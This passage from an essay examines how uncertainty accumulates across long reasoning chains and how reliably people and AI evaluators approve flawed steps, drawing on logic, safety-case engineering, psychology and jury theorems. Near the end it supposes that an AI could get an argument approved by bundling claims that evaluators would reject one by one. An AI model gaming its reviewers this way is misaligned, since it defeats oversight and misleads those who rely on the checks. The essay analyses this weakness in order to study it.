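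- *r*: Last week's blood test was normal (2/11).
- *s*: The patient owns a bicycle (4/11).

The conclusion is that the patient takes 100 mg a day and has either taken it before without harm or had a normal blood test. Adding up the four uncertainties gives a limit of 9/11. But the bicycle is irrelevant to the conclusion, and leaving it out reduces the limit to 5/11.

The limit can go lower still, because the conclusion needs only one of *q* and *r*. Adams and Levine call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows without them. Here *p* is essential by itself, while *q* and *r* are essential only as a pair. A premise's degree of essentialness is 1 divided by the size of the smallest essential set it belongs to, ignoring sets that would still be essential with a member removed. That makes it 1 for *p* and 1/2 for *q* and *r*. The bicycle belongs to no such set, so its degree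 is 0. Adams and Levine proved that each uncertainty can be multiplied by its premise's degree before adding:

U(conclusion) ≤ 1/11 + ½ × (2/11 + 2/11) = 3/11

This makes sense, because the conclusion is false only if *p* is false or *q* and *r* are both false. The chance that both are false can't be higher than the chance that *q* is false, which is 2/11. Adding the 1/11 for *p* gives 3/11 again. (If *q* and *r* had different uncertainties, this reasoning would give a tighter limit than the weights do, since the smaller of the two is below their average.)

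Adams and Levine think that people who reason from many uncertain premises usually rely on redundancy like this. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, whose uncertainties add up to 1,000%, so the sum puts no useful limit on the conclusion's uncertainty. But "at least 600 are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. Each of those answers therefore has a degree of essentialness of 1/30, and the conclusion's uncertainty is at most about 21%. If the errors are independent, that uncertainty is less than one in a billion.

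Independence made little difference to the chain of twenty steps, lowering 12.8% to 12.1%, but it makes a much larger difference here. It also matters much more when the AI gives two separate twenty-step arguments for the same conclusion, because the conclusion can be false only if both arguments contain an error. If those errors are independent, the chance of that is 12.1% of 12.1%, or about 1.5%. If both arguments rely on the same handbook, they might fail together, and the logic alone guarantees only that the chance is at most 12.8%. Making a single argument twice as long raises that limit to 25.6%.

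Even 1.5% is probably optimistic. If the dose is unsafe, both arguments that it is safe must contain an error, so the errors are connected through the conclusion even if the arguments share no source. Adams and Levine distinguish independence, an inductive assumption that needs evidence from experience, from what logic guarantees. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is logically valid but only the assumption of independence justifies relying on it.

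### Accepting each step and accepting the whole

An evaluator usually has to answer yes or no rather than give a probability. Suppose the pharmacist decides to accept every claim that is at least 99% likely. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is 99% likely, so the pharmacist accepts it, along with the same claim about every other ticket. Together, these hundred claims imply that no ticket will win, which the pharmacist knows is false. This is the lottery paradox, which Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, traces to his own work of 1961. The conclusion's uncertainty here equals the sum of the premises' uncertainties, 100 times 1% or 100%, because exactly one of the claims is false and so two errors never coincide.

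The preface paradox is closer to what evaluators do. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but says in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Both attitudes are reasonable, although the statements and the preface can't all be true. If the book has 200 statements, each with the same 0.64% chance of being wrong as an approved step, and the errors are independent, there is a 72% chance of at least one mistake.

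Some philosophers have tried to solve the lottery paradox by refusing to accept that any particular ticket will lose. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a claim only if it is more probable than each of its rivals. Kyburg objects that this fails when the tickets have slightly different chances. One could then accept that the ticket least likely to win will lose, then that the next one will, and so on, until one accepts that the last ticket will win, though its chance may be tiny. John Pollock wanted to treat the lottery and preface paradoxes differently, because one ticket's losing makes the others more likely to win, whereas the statements in a book needn't affect each other. But many real lotteries draw each ticket's result independently, and the paradox still arises. Rules about lottery tickets also don't help the author decide what to do about the preface.

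The main reply is to give up the rule that anyone who accepts A and accepts B may also accept "A and B". Kyburg keeps the idea of acceptance but limits what a person may accept by combining claims. If they accept each claim at 99%, they can accept what follows from any single one at 99%, but what follows from five of them only at 95%. Edgington prefers to think in degrees of belief. On this view, the rule seems natural because combining two nearly certain beliefs reduces confidence very little, and the loss becomes serious only after many repetitions.

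Kyburg's version lets people accept sets of claims that can't all be true, which doesn't bother him much. Scientists can be sure that each measurement, taken on its own, is accurate to within three standard deviations, and just as sure that at least one of a thousand or so measurements is not. There is no particular measurement they ought to throw out. Likewise, the pharmacist can approve each of the twenty steps for good reasons and still refuse to approve the conclusion without being irrational.

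### The sum of doubts in safety engineering

Before engineers can put an aircraft or a reactor into service, they have to make an argument from many parts. An assurance case is an argument of this kind, with evidence at the bottom and a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two ways to calculate confidence in the top claim. Their "sum of doubts" adds up the probabilities that the supporting claims are false, as the Suppes–Adams theorem does. The other multiplies the probabilities that the supporting claims are true, which assumes that the claims are independent or that each probability already accounts for the truth of the others.

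The two methods agree closely when the doubts are small. If a claim rests on four others and each is 99% likely, both give 96%. If each is 90% likely, adding the doubts gives 60% and multiplying the probabilities gives 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby also calculated confidence in the top claim when each of the four claims rests on four more, and so on, with 99% confidence in every piece of evidence. Adding the doubts gives 96% for one level, 84% for two, 36% for three and zero for four. Multiplying the probabilities gives only 7% for four levels, where the case rests on 256 pieces of evidence.

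Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part claims that if criminals use the AI for a new type of attack, its developer will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim rests on three others: that monitoring detects every new attack within a day, that staff update the safety case within five days, and that they can switch the system off within one more. With their side conditions, these come to seven components that each need a probability. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the claim is just a fragment of the whole case. (They say that the sum is exact if the doubts are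 independent. It is exact if no two of the components can fail together. Independent failures sometimes coincide, which makes the sum slightly too high.)

These calculations seem to penalise thoroughness, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that small steps can be much more certain than a large one. If five small steps with an uncertainty of 0.5% each replace a single leap with an uncertainty of 5%, the total falls to 2.5%. The DO-178C standard for aircraft software lets developers check less critical code directly against its high-level requirements, but requires an intermediate set of requirements for more critical software. An AI can't make its reasoning safer by writing fewer steps, because the remaining inferences still carry the doubts about whatever it skipped.

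In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of both methods because the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and the methods took little account of how the parts of an argument worked together. Bloomfield and Rushby now use different formulas for different kinds of support, and still add up the doubts for some kinds. The theorem still holds for a chain where the conclusion needs every step, and the steps alone give the doctor no better guarantee.

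When the parts cover separate situations, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and the engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system can handle them. The weighted average is 90.5%, whereas adding the doubts would give only 65%. The average suits questions about a single occasion when only one of the situations arises, such as whether the next flight will be safe. If the engineers want to know whether the system can handle *all* the situations, they still need to add the doubts.

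Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts when combining different kinds of evidence about the same claim. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But the engineers may be only 90% sure that the methods are independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. That estimate can't be right, because it treats the evidence as worthless if the methods overlap. Their own rule for complete overlap is to keep the higher confidence, which is 95%. Weighting 99.5% by the 90% chance that the methods are independent enough, and 95% by the 10% chance that they aren't, gives about 99%.

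## How well people judge single steps

The 30% of wrong steps that the pharmacist approves is a made-up figure. In studies of real evaluators, the approval rate for bad reasoning ranged from almost zero to about three quarters, and it depended a lot on whether the conclusion already looked right.

### Steps that people wrote themselves

P-FOLIO is a collection of logic puzzles with step-by-step solutions by human annotators, who listed the premises or earlier steps behind each new step. AI researchers use such solutions as a standard for judging an AI's reasoning, and Ansari and Liza checked whether they are suitable for that use. An AI model, o3-mini, translated each step into formal logic. A program called Z3 then checked whether the cited premises could all be true while the step was false. If they could not, the step follows from them.

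Of the 386 solutions, 202 (52.3%) passed every check, and most of the failures were about citations. Z3 tested 1,305 steps and found 230 that didn't follow from what the annotator had cited, but 191 of them did follow when it could use all the puzzle's premises. For example, one annotator concluded that some German politician was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The annotator cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but not the premise that he was a German politician. The tablet argument would fail in the same way if the AI wrote "so the dose is within the limit" and cited only the daily dose, but the missing citation wouldn't make the claim any less true.

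Ansari and Liza checked the other 39 steps by hand. In 11 cases the translation was wrong, and in 7 the dataset's formal version of a premise was wrong. The remaining 21 were human reasoning errors, or 1.6% of the steps tested. P-FOLIO's makers had people cross-check the solutions, so a second reader probably missed some of these errors too. At 1.6% per step, the chances of error in a twenty-step chain would add up to 32%.

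The true rate could be somewhat higher. Another 209 steps weren't tested, many because the puzzle's formal vocabulary couldn't express them. A bad translation can also let a bad step pass. Ansari and Liza checked the translations of 50 steps that had passed and judged 46 faithful. Of the other four, one changed the step's meaning and three were stronger than the original steps. The verdicts on those three steps still hold, because if the stronger claim follows, so does the weaker one.

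### Believable conclusions

One of the 21 errors concerns "As It Was", a song by Harry Styles. According to one premise, it is false that the song "is classical music that Max listens to and is from the 12th century". The annotator concluded, among other things, that the song is not from the 12th century. This doesn't follow, because the premise only rules out all parts of the description being true together. But the conclusion is obviously true, which may be why nobody objected.

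Psychologists call this belief bias: people tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. The classic experiments are by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They gave students short arguments and asked whether the conclusion had to be true if the premises were. Two of the arguments went like this:

- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
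- No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. So some millionaires are not rich people.

Both arguments have the same invalid form. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, the first argument would have true premises and a false conclusion. Across the experiments, students accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

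Later experiments have found the same pattern, but psychologists disagree about whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or just more willing to call an argument valid. Students accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but only 18 points more often when the conclusions were believable. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, argued that such differences are a poor measure of logical ability. On their analysis, people distinguish valid from invalid arguments about equally well in both cases, but are more willing to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion. If they are right, people could reduce false approvals by being stricter with conclusions they find agreeable, but they would also reject more sound steps.

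Belief bias does little harm to someone whose beliefs are true, but the doctor wants the pharmacist's tick as additional evidence. If the pharmacist approves step 5 because 100 mg a day sounds like a normal dose, the tick adds nothing to that opinion, which the doctor could have got without showing the pharmacist any reasoning.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

An evaluator who can work out the answer has another shortcut, which is to check only the last line. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives an example in which Mr. Benson buys 12 concert tickets at $40 each and gets 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The solution starts with what somebody else paid. It puts the discount at $2 per ticket and, on the next line, at $0.02 per ticket. It then subtracts two lots of $2 from $480 and gets $478. The last line still gives the correct total, $476, so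 an evaluator who checks only that line will approve every step.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took sound solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They removed a step, shuffled the steps, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a premise from the question so that the solution relied on information the question didn't give. They recruited 195 American adults with at least a secondary education, who each solved three school-level problems and graded nine solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct with no flaws in the reasoning. Nine AI models did the same tasks on a larger and partly harder set.

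| Kind of solution | Full marks from people | Full marks from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% to 96.6% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 19.7% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 25.5% | 16.6% to 74.8% |

The 25.5% directly measures false approval by people, though for whole solutions rather than steps. These participants were about 3.3 times as likely to approve a sound solution as a flawed one with the right answer, close to the ratio in the pharmacist's hypothetical record (95% against 30%). They earned a bonus for every correct grade and had seen examples of the flaws beforehand, so people who check AI reasoning as part of a busy day may well do worse.

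The AI models were excellent at rejecting bad reasoning when the final answer was also wrong, but much worse when the answer was right. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate of false approval, 16.6%, and the much older o1 had the highest. Sun and colleagues tested the cause on four models whose inner workings are open to researchers. They took flawed solutions that a model had approved and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to rejection.

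Whether the answer was right made a difference of only 6 points for people. Sun and colleagues connect this with the theory that humans evolved to be on guard against misleading arguments. Another possible explanation is that people often don't know the right answer, so seeing it can't sway them. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems, while every AI model solved at least 94.7%.

It is also debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes. People did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step. In one, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction of 15. A reader who gives this full marks has broken the grading rules, but has probably done the subtraction in their head. Missing steps are gaps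 in justification, like most of the failures in P-FOLIO.

Even some of the circular solutions are not clear-cut. One is for a problem about a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. Its argument, in very pompous language, is that there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the only number that completes the set of 60 when doubled for the cars. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues count that as a rationalisation because the solution never derives the 20. But 20 trucks and 40 cars do make 60 vehicles, and the solution more or less includes that check.

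The deleted premises matter more to the doctor. If a solution supplies a missing number without a source, as the tablet argument did with the 150 mg limit, reading it charitably doesn't make the number reliable.

### Evaluators who know the answer

An evaluator may also learn the answer from someone else. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI evaluators and difficult physics questions. Three AI models wrote 237 solutions, in numbered steps, to 79 questions. The researchers planted no errors. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two AI models annotated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. By this standard, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step.

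Most of the false steps in those 24 solutions did not affect the answer. The AI corrected the error later, made it in a side remark, or made it in a calculation where a small error didn't matter. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The AI correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass.

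Eight AI models then judged the solutions. Without the correct answer, they approved 38% of the flawed solutions and 66% of the sound ones on average. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the models approved 76% of the sound solutions and flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. But there is no sign that it helped them with the 24 solutions that had false steps and right answers. They flagged 8 points fewer of these, although with so few solutions the real effect could be anything from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 3.

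Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and certified those answers as correct. The models flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had no certified answer. In 98 of the 177 cases (55%) where a model had previously identified the exact false step, it approved the solution after seeing the false certificate. A true certificate had that effect only twice. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong answer, flagging rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a reasoning step that was correct by the researchers' standard.

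As Yeadon and colleagues point out, this isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who trusts the certificate has good reason to suspect a mistake in any argument against it. But the same thing could happen to a pharmacist who hears that a consultant has already confirmed the dose, and then reads step 4. It's unclear how strongly people would react, since the participants in Sun's experiment relied on the answer much less than the AI models did. Certificates can also be false by mistake. The physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test for AI systems, and of the 99 that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

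### Finding the false step

An evaluator can correctly reject a solution and still approve its false step. For example, the pharmacist might object to step 5 of the tablet argument because the dose seems high, but approve the 150 mg limit in step 4, which is the error that made the argument go wrong.

False approval of a step is common, at least among AI evaluators. Yeadon and colleagues asked each model to name the *first* false step. Without the correct answer, the models found no error in 38% of cases and named a step that came too late in another 21%, so they approved the first false step at least 59% of the time. In a further 15% of cases they named a step that came too early, which doesn't show whether they would have approved the actual first false step. With the correct answer, they found no error in only 17% of cases but named too late a step in 35%, so the rate of false approval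 was at least 51%. Supplying the answer more than halved the number of flawed solutions in which the models found no error, but they approved the first false step almost as often as before.

People also find it hard to locate the first error in a solution. In a pilot study for the same project, six annotators judged 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where the first error was. When two people disagree about where the first error is, at least one of them is wrong if there is a single right answer. But adjacent steps were often both defensible, and agreement rose to 64% when the researchers counted answers one step apart as the same.

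Rejecting the flawed solutions may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the conclusion. It is not enough if a doctor copies approved steps into a file, or if developers use the approvals of individual steps to train an AI.

### An AI that is usually right

Unlike the participants in Sun's experiment, evaluators often can't do the mathematics themselves and have to decide how far to trust the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right;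 it answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

The participants with the list ended up right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote. They may have caught some mistakes, but for every wrong answer they rejected, they must on average have rejected at least one right answer.

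Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research meant to test them. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research had some value. Participants often wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as confirmation. That is reasonable if the research would probably have turned up a contradiction, but here it probably wouldn't have. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to help. Similarly, a pharmacist who looks up the 150 mg limit in a general handbook will find nothing to contradict it, because the handbook doesn't account for this patient's kidneys.

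Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose participants answered difficult questions better with an AI's help than they or the AI could alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants did best when they didn't talk to the AI at all, and worse the longer the conversation went on. This fits with participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the AI. That strategy improves the score, but it provides no check on the AI when the evaluator doesn't know the answer.

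These results concern whole answers with an explanation attached, and GPT-4 is an old model. The explanation's effect seems to depend on how easy it is to check. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in some of the maze-solving experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made checking much less work than solving the maze unaided.

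Writing out the steps can help people catch errors. A pharmacist can check "Two tablets of 50 mg make 100 mg" in a second, and is more likely to notice an error when the step is written out than when only the total is given. "This patient's safe limit is 150 mg" is just as short, but checking it requires a blood test. The pharmacist may also trust this claim more than they should because it appears next to arithmetic that is obviously right.

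### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers often report how often evaluators agree, because they have no independent way to check who is right. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered well-known logic puzzles so that the familiar solutions no longer worked, and gave them to AI models. People then sorted each sentence of the models' reasoning into categories, such as a sound step, a bad inference from a correct premise, or a correct conclusion from a flawed premise. To label reasoning on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o imitate the human labels, and it matched 71% of them. Another automatic evaluator, which only compared final answers with the answer key, agreed with people about 96% of the time.

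Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so they take 71% to be GPT-4o's accuracy. Strictly, this figure only measures how well GPT-4o reproduces human judgement. If the annotators tended to overlook a certain kind of error, a model that matched their labels perfectly would miss it too and still score 100%.

Agreement can also be high because there is little to disagree about. In the physics pilot, annotators rated each solution's coherence, and 92% of all ratings had the same value. Two people who gave that rating 92% of the time without reading anything would agree about 85% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question because the answers contained almost no information. Agreement would be similarly uninformative if the tablet argument's author gets 98% of its steps right, because two pharmacists who ticked every step would always agree and miss every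 error.

When two evaluators give different verdicts on the same step, at most one of them can be right. If they agree on 71% of labels, at least one of them is wrong on each of the other 29%, so their average accuracy can't be above 85.5%. In the physics study, the human and AI annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases, so their average accuracy was at most about 90%. Their agreement doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because they may have missed the same errors.

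This reasoning assumes that there is a right verdict, but experts sometimes disagree about what it is. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed, and those who had called it valid usually kept to their verdict even after seeing a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Some of them had perhaps missed the problem at first, but the others must have seen it and thought it didn't matter, and a count of "missed errors" would not have distinguished the two groups.

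None of these experiments measured how often pharmacists approve false dose limits, or how often mathematicians approve false lemmas in new proofs by an AI. The students in the belief-bias experiments had to assume the premises were true. Sun's participants graded whole solutions to school problems, and the 59% for single steps comes from AI evaluators. A hospital could measure its own rate by inserting false limits into the arguments its pharmacists review and counting how many they approve. It would have to choose the false limits carefully, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes.

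## Approval by several evaluators

A hospital whose pharmacists approve too many false limits could ask three of them about each step and follow the majority. Suppose each pharmacist judges a step correctly 80% of the time, whether the step is true or false, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if any one of them is wrong and the other two are right:

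P(majority right) = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the majority is right 89.6% of the time, rising to 94.2% with five pharmacists and 98.8% with eleven. This is an instance of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number n of people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k that makes a majority, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half, this chance is higher than p and approaches certainty as the group grows.

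If each evaluator is right less than half the time, a majority of them is right even less often. Three pharmacists who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a very large group would almost always be wrong. The AI models in the physics study by Yeadon's group were right less than half the time on the first false step, which they approved at least 59% of the time. If three evaluators each independently approved such steps 59% of the time, the majority would approve 63% of them.

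The doctor may want to require more than a simple majority. The pharmacist in the earlier calculation approved 95% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones, which left 0.64% of the approved steps wrong. With three independent pharmacists like that, a majority vote lowers the figure to 0.44%, and requiring all three to approve lowers it to 0.06%. However, requiring all three would also reject 14% of the correct steps. List notes in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that criminal trials often require more than a simple majority for a similar reason, to avoid convicting the innocent.

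### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

If the three pharmacists always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than one pharmacist alone. Weaker influence does less harm. Suppose each pharmacist sometimes copies a senior consultant and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy. When the consultant is wrong, a pharmacist who copies 30% of the time is still right 56% of the time (70% of 80%), so a large group will usually outvote the consultant. If they copy more than 37.5% of the time, each is right less than half the time in those cases, and a large group will usually repeat the consultant's mistake.

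Pharmacists who never talk to each other can also make the same mistakes. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. But jurors' votes have a later common cause, the evidence they all saw. The pharmacists likewise all read the same patient file. If the files of one in ten kidney patients omit the disease, a panel that relies on the files will miss about a tenth of the false limits for kidney patients, however large the panel is.

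Some steps are also harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the AI's false steps are arithmetic slips, which each pharmacist catches 99% of the time, and half are limits that ignore something about the patient, which each catches 41% of the time. Each pharmacist then catches 70% of false steps on average. A majority vote of three catches 68%, and a huge panel would catch only 50%, because it would catch every slip and miss every bad limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, and the example shows how it can arise. The pharmacists are independent on the bad limits alone, but they aren't competent. Across all the false steps, they are competent on average but not independent, because they tend to miss the same ones.

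### When the premises win and the conclusion loses

Voting on several connected claims causes a different problem, which can arise even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose the patient may take the dose if, and only if, it is within the safe limit and doesn't interact with the patient's other medicine. Three pharmacists judge as follows:

| | Within the limit? | No interaction? | May the patient take it? |
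|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist | yes | yes | yes |
| Second pharmacist | yes | no | no |
| Third pharmacist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, a majority accepts each premise of an argument but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. Two of the three judges accept each premise, but two reject the conclusion. The paper also describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each worker rejects a different one of three premises (the danger is serious, the device is effective, the loss is bearable), so two of the three accept each premise, but all three vote against the purchase.

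A longer argument can widen the gap between approval of each step and approval of the whole. If twenty pharmacists check a twenty-step argument and each objects to a different step, 95% of them approve each step, but none accepts the whole argument. Objections add up across evaluators much as uncertainties add up across steps.

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule removes the problem entirely. Suppose a rule has to accept any combination of rational individual views and treat all evaluators alike and all claims alike, so that the group's verdict on any claim depends in the same way on who accepts it. Such a rule can't always give the group a complete and consistent set of verdicts that includes everything that follows from them. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements, for example by letting one person decide, or by endorsing only claims with very large majorities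 and leaving the rest open. With k claims, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k ensures consistency. For twenty steps and a conclusion, that is more than 20/21, or about 95.2%, so twenty pharmacists would have to be unanimous.

The group can also decide which votes count. In premise-based voting, it votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so the patient in the table gets the dose. In conclusion-based voting, each pharmacist works out the answer privately and the group votes only on the answer, so the patient doesn't get the dose.

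### Which vote finds the truth

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared the two procedures with the help of the jury theorem. The model in their shorter paper, *Democracy and Argument*, assumes that every evaluator is equally likely to judge each premise correctly, that all these judgements are independent, and that the premises themselves are independent and equally likely to be true. For three evaluators with 80% accuracy, the formulas give these chances of a correct verdict on the conclusion:

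| The facts | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One premise false | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both premises false | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Premise-based voting is better than conclusion-based voting at accepting true conclusions but worse at rejecting false ones, because it can accept a conclusion that most evaluators reject. Which method is right more often overall depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, premise-based voting is right 90.1% of the time and conclusion-based voting 89.1%. If each is true only a fifth of the time, premise-based voting is right 95.5% of the time and conclusion-based voting 96.3%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that premise-based voting is better in most cases, but that conclusion-based voting can be better when there are few evaluators, their accuracy is low and the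 premises are rarely true.

List objects to summing up a procedure in one figure like this. A test for a very rare disease that always comes out negative is right almost every time, but it is useless. For a related reason, the overall score is not enough for the doctor, who wants to know how far to trust a *yes*. Premise-based voting has the better overall record, but its approvals are less trustworthy. With premises that are true half the time, a conclusion it accepts is true 80.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for conclusion-based voting.

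A group can also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Suppose the dose is over the limit because of the patient's kidneys and there is no interaction, but two of the pharmacists think there is an interaction and that the kidneys don't matter. They correctly reject the dose. The doctor then replaces the other medicine but keeps the patient on 100 mg a day, which is still 20 mg over the limit.

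A group is right for the right reasons when it judges every premise correctly as well as the conclusion. Premise-based voting is always at least as likely to achieve this as conclusion-based voting. If a majority of evaluators are each right about both premises, then a majority is right about the first premise and a majority is right about the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities can consist of different people. With three evaluators who are each 80% likely to judge a given premise correctly, premise-based voting has an 80.3% chance (0.896²) of being right for the right reasons, while the chance that at least two evaluators are each right about both premises is 70.5%.

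In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) think this comparison is unfair, because it counts the group as wrong whenever no complete view of the premises has more than half the votes. They let the most popular complete view win, with the first evaluator breaking ties. That raises the 70.5% to 75.4% in this example, still below 80.3%. They also prove that, if evaluators are independent and right more than half the time, premise-based voting is the best "unbiased" procedure for judging the whole situation correctly, where "unbiased" means treating each premise in the same way as its negation. Requiring unanimous approval is biased in this sense, so the theorem is no reason for a doctor who mainly fears false approvals to avoid that requirement.

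### Long chains and hidden flaws

Conclusion-based voting fails for long arguments if evaluators accept a conclusion only when they accept every step. A pharmacist who approves 95% of correct steps will approve twenty correct steps in a row only 36% of the time, if those judgements are independent. A large panel of such pharmacists would reject almost every sound twenty-step argument if they voted on the conclusion, but accept almost every one if they voted on each step. List shows that conclusion-based voting can fail with only two steps, since someone who accepts each of two true premises 65% of the time accepts both only 42% of the time.

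But people sometimes judge an argument as a whole instead of combining their judgments of its steps. List imagines experts who must judge whether a space shuttle is safe. If a component is faulty, each expert has a better than even chance of sensing that something is wrong, but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty one. A large committee voting on the shuttle as a whole will probably get it right, but if it votes on each component, it will probably pass them all and declare the shuttle safe.

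People who check a difficult proof may well agree that it fails without agreeing on which step is false. The annotators in the physics pilot agreed far more often on whether a solution contained an error than on where the first error was. Suppose 100 mathematicians read a proof with one false step, and 60 of them think it fails, but no more than 15 blame the same step. In a vote on each step, every step passes by at least 85 to 15, but in a vote on the whole proof, it fails by 60 to 40. Which procedure is better depends on whether the evaluators judge steps or whole proofs more reliably. When nobody knows, it seems sensible to take both votes and recheck the proof if they conflict.

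The result of premise-based voting also depends on how the writer divides the argument into steps. Suppose one pharmacist believes only that the patient has tolerated the drug before, another believes only that last week's blood test was normal, and a third believes neither. They would reject each claim two to one. But if the AI combines the claims into a single step, "The patient has tolerated the drug before or had a normal blood test", they would accept it two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this instability and leave open how serious it is. It seems fairly serious when the AI chooses the steps, because an AI could get an argument approved by combining claims that would be rejected separately.

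Evaluators can also manipulate the vote. In the table above, the second pharmacist thinks the dose is dangerous because of an interaction. This pharmacist can keep the patient from getting the dose by falsely voting that it is also over the limit, which defeats the premise that it is within the limit. The motive is decent, but the false vote will mislead anyone who later uses the votes to find out what pharmacists think about the limit. Conclusion-based voting gives the second pharmacist no reason to lie.

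### Ten papers with one assumption

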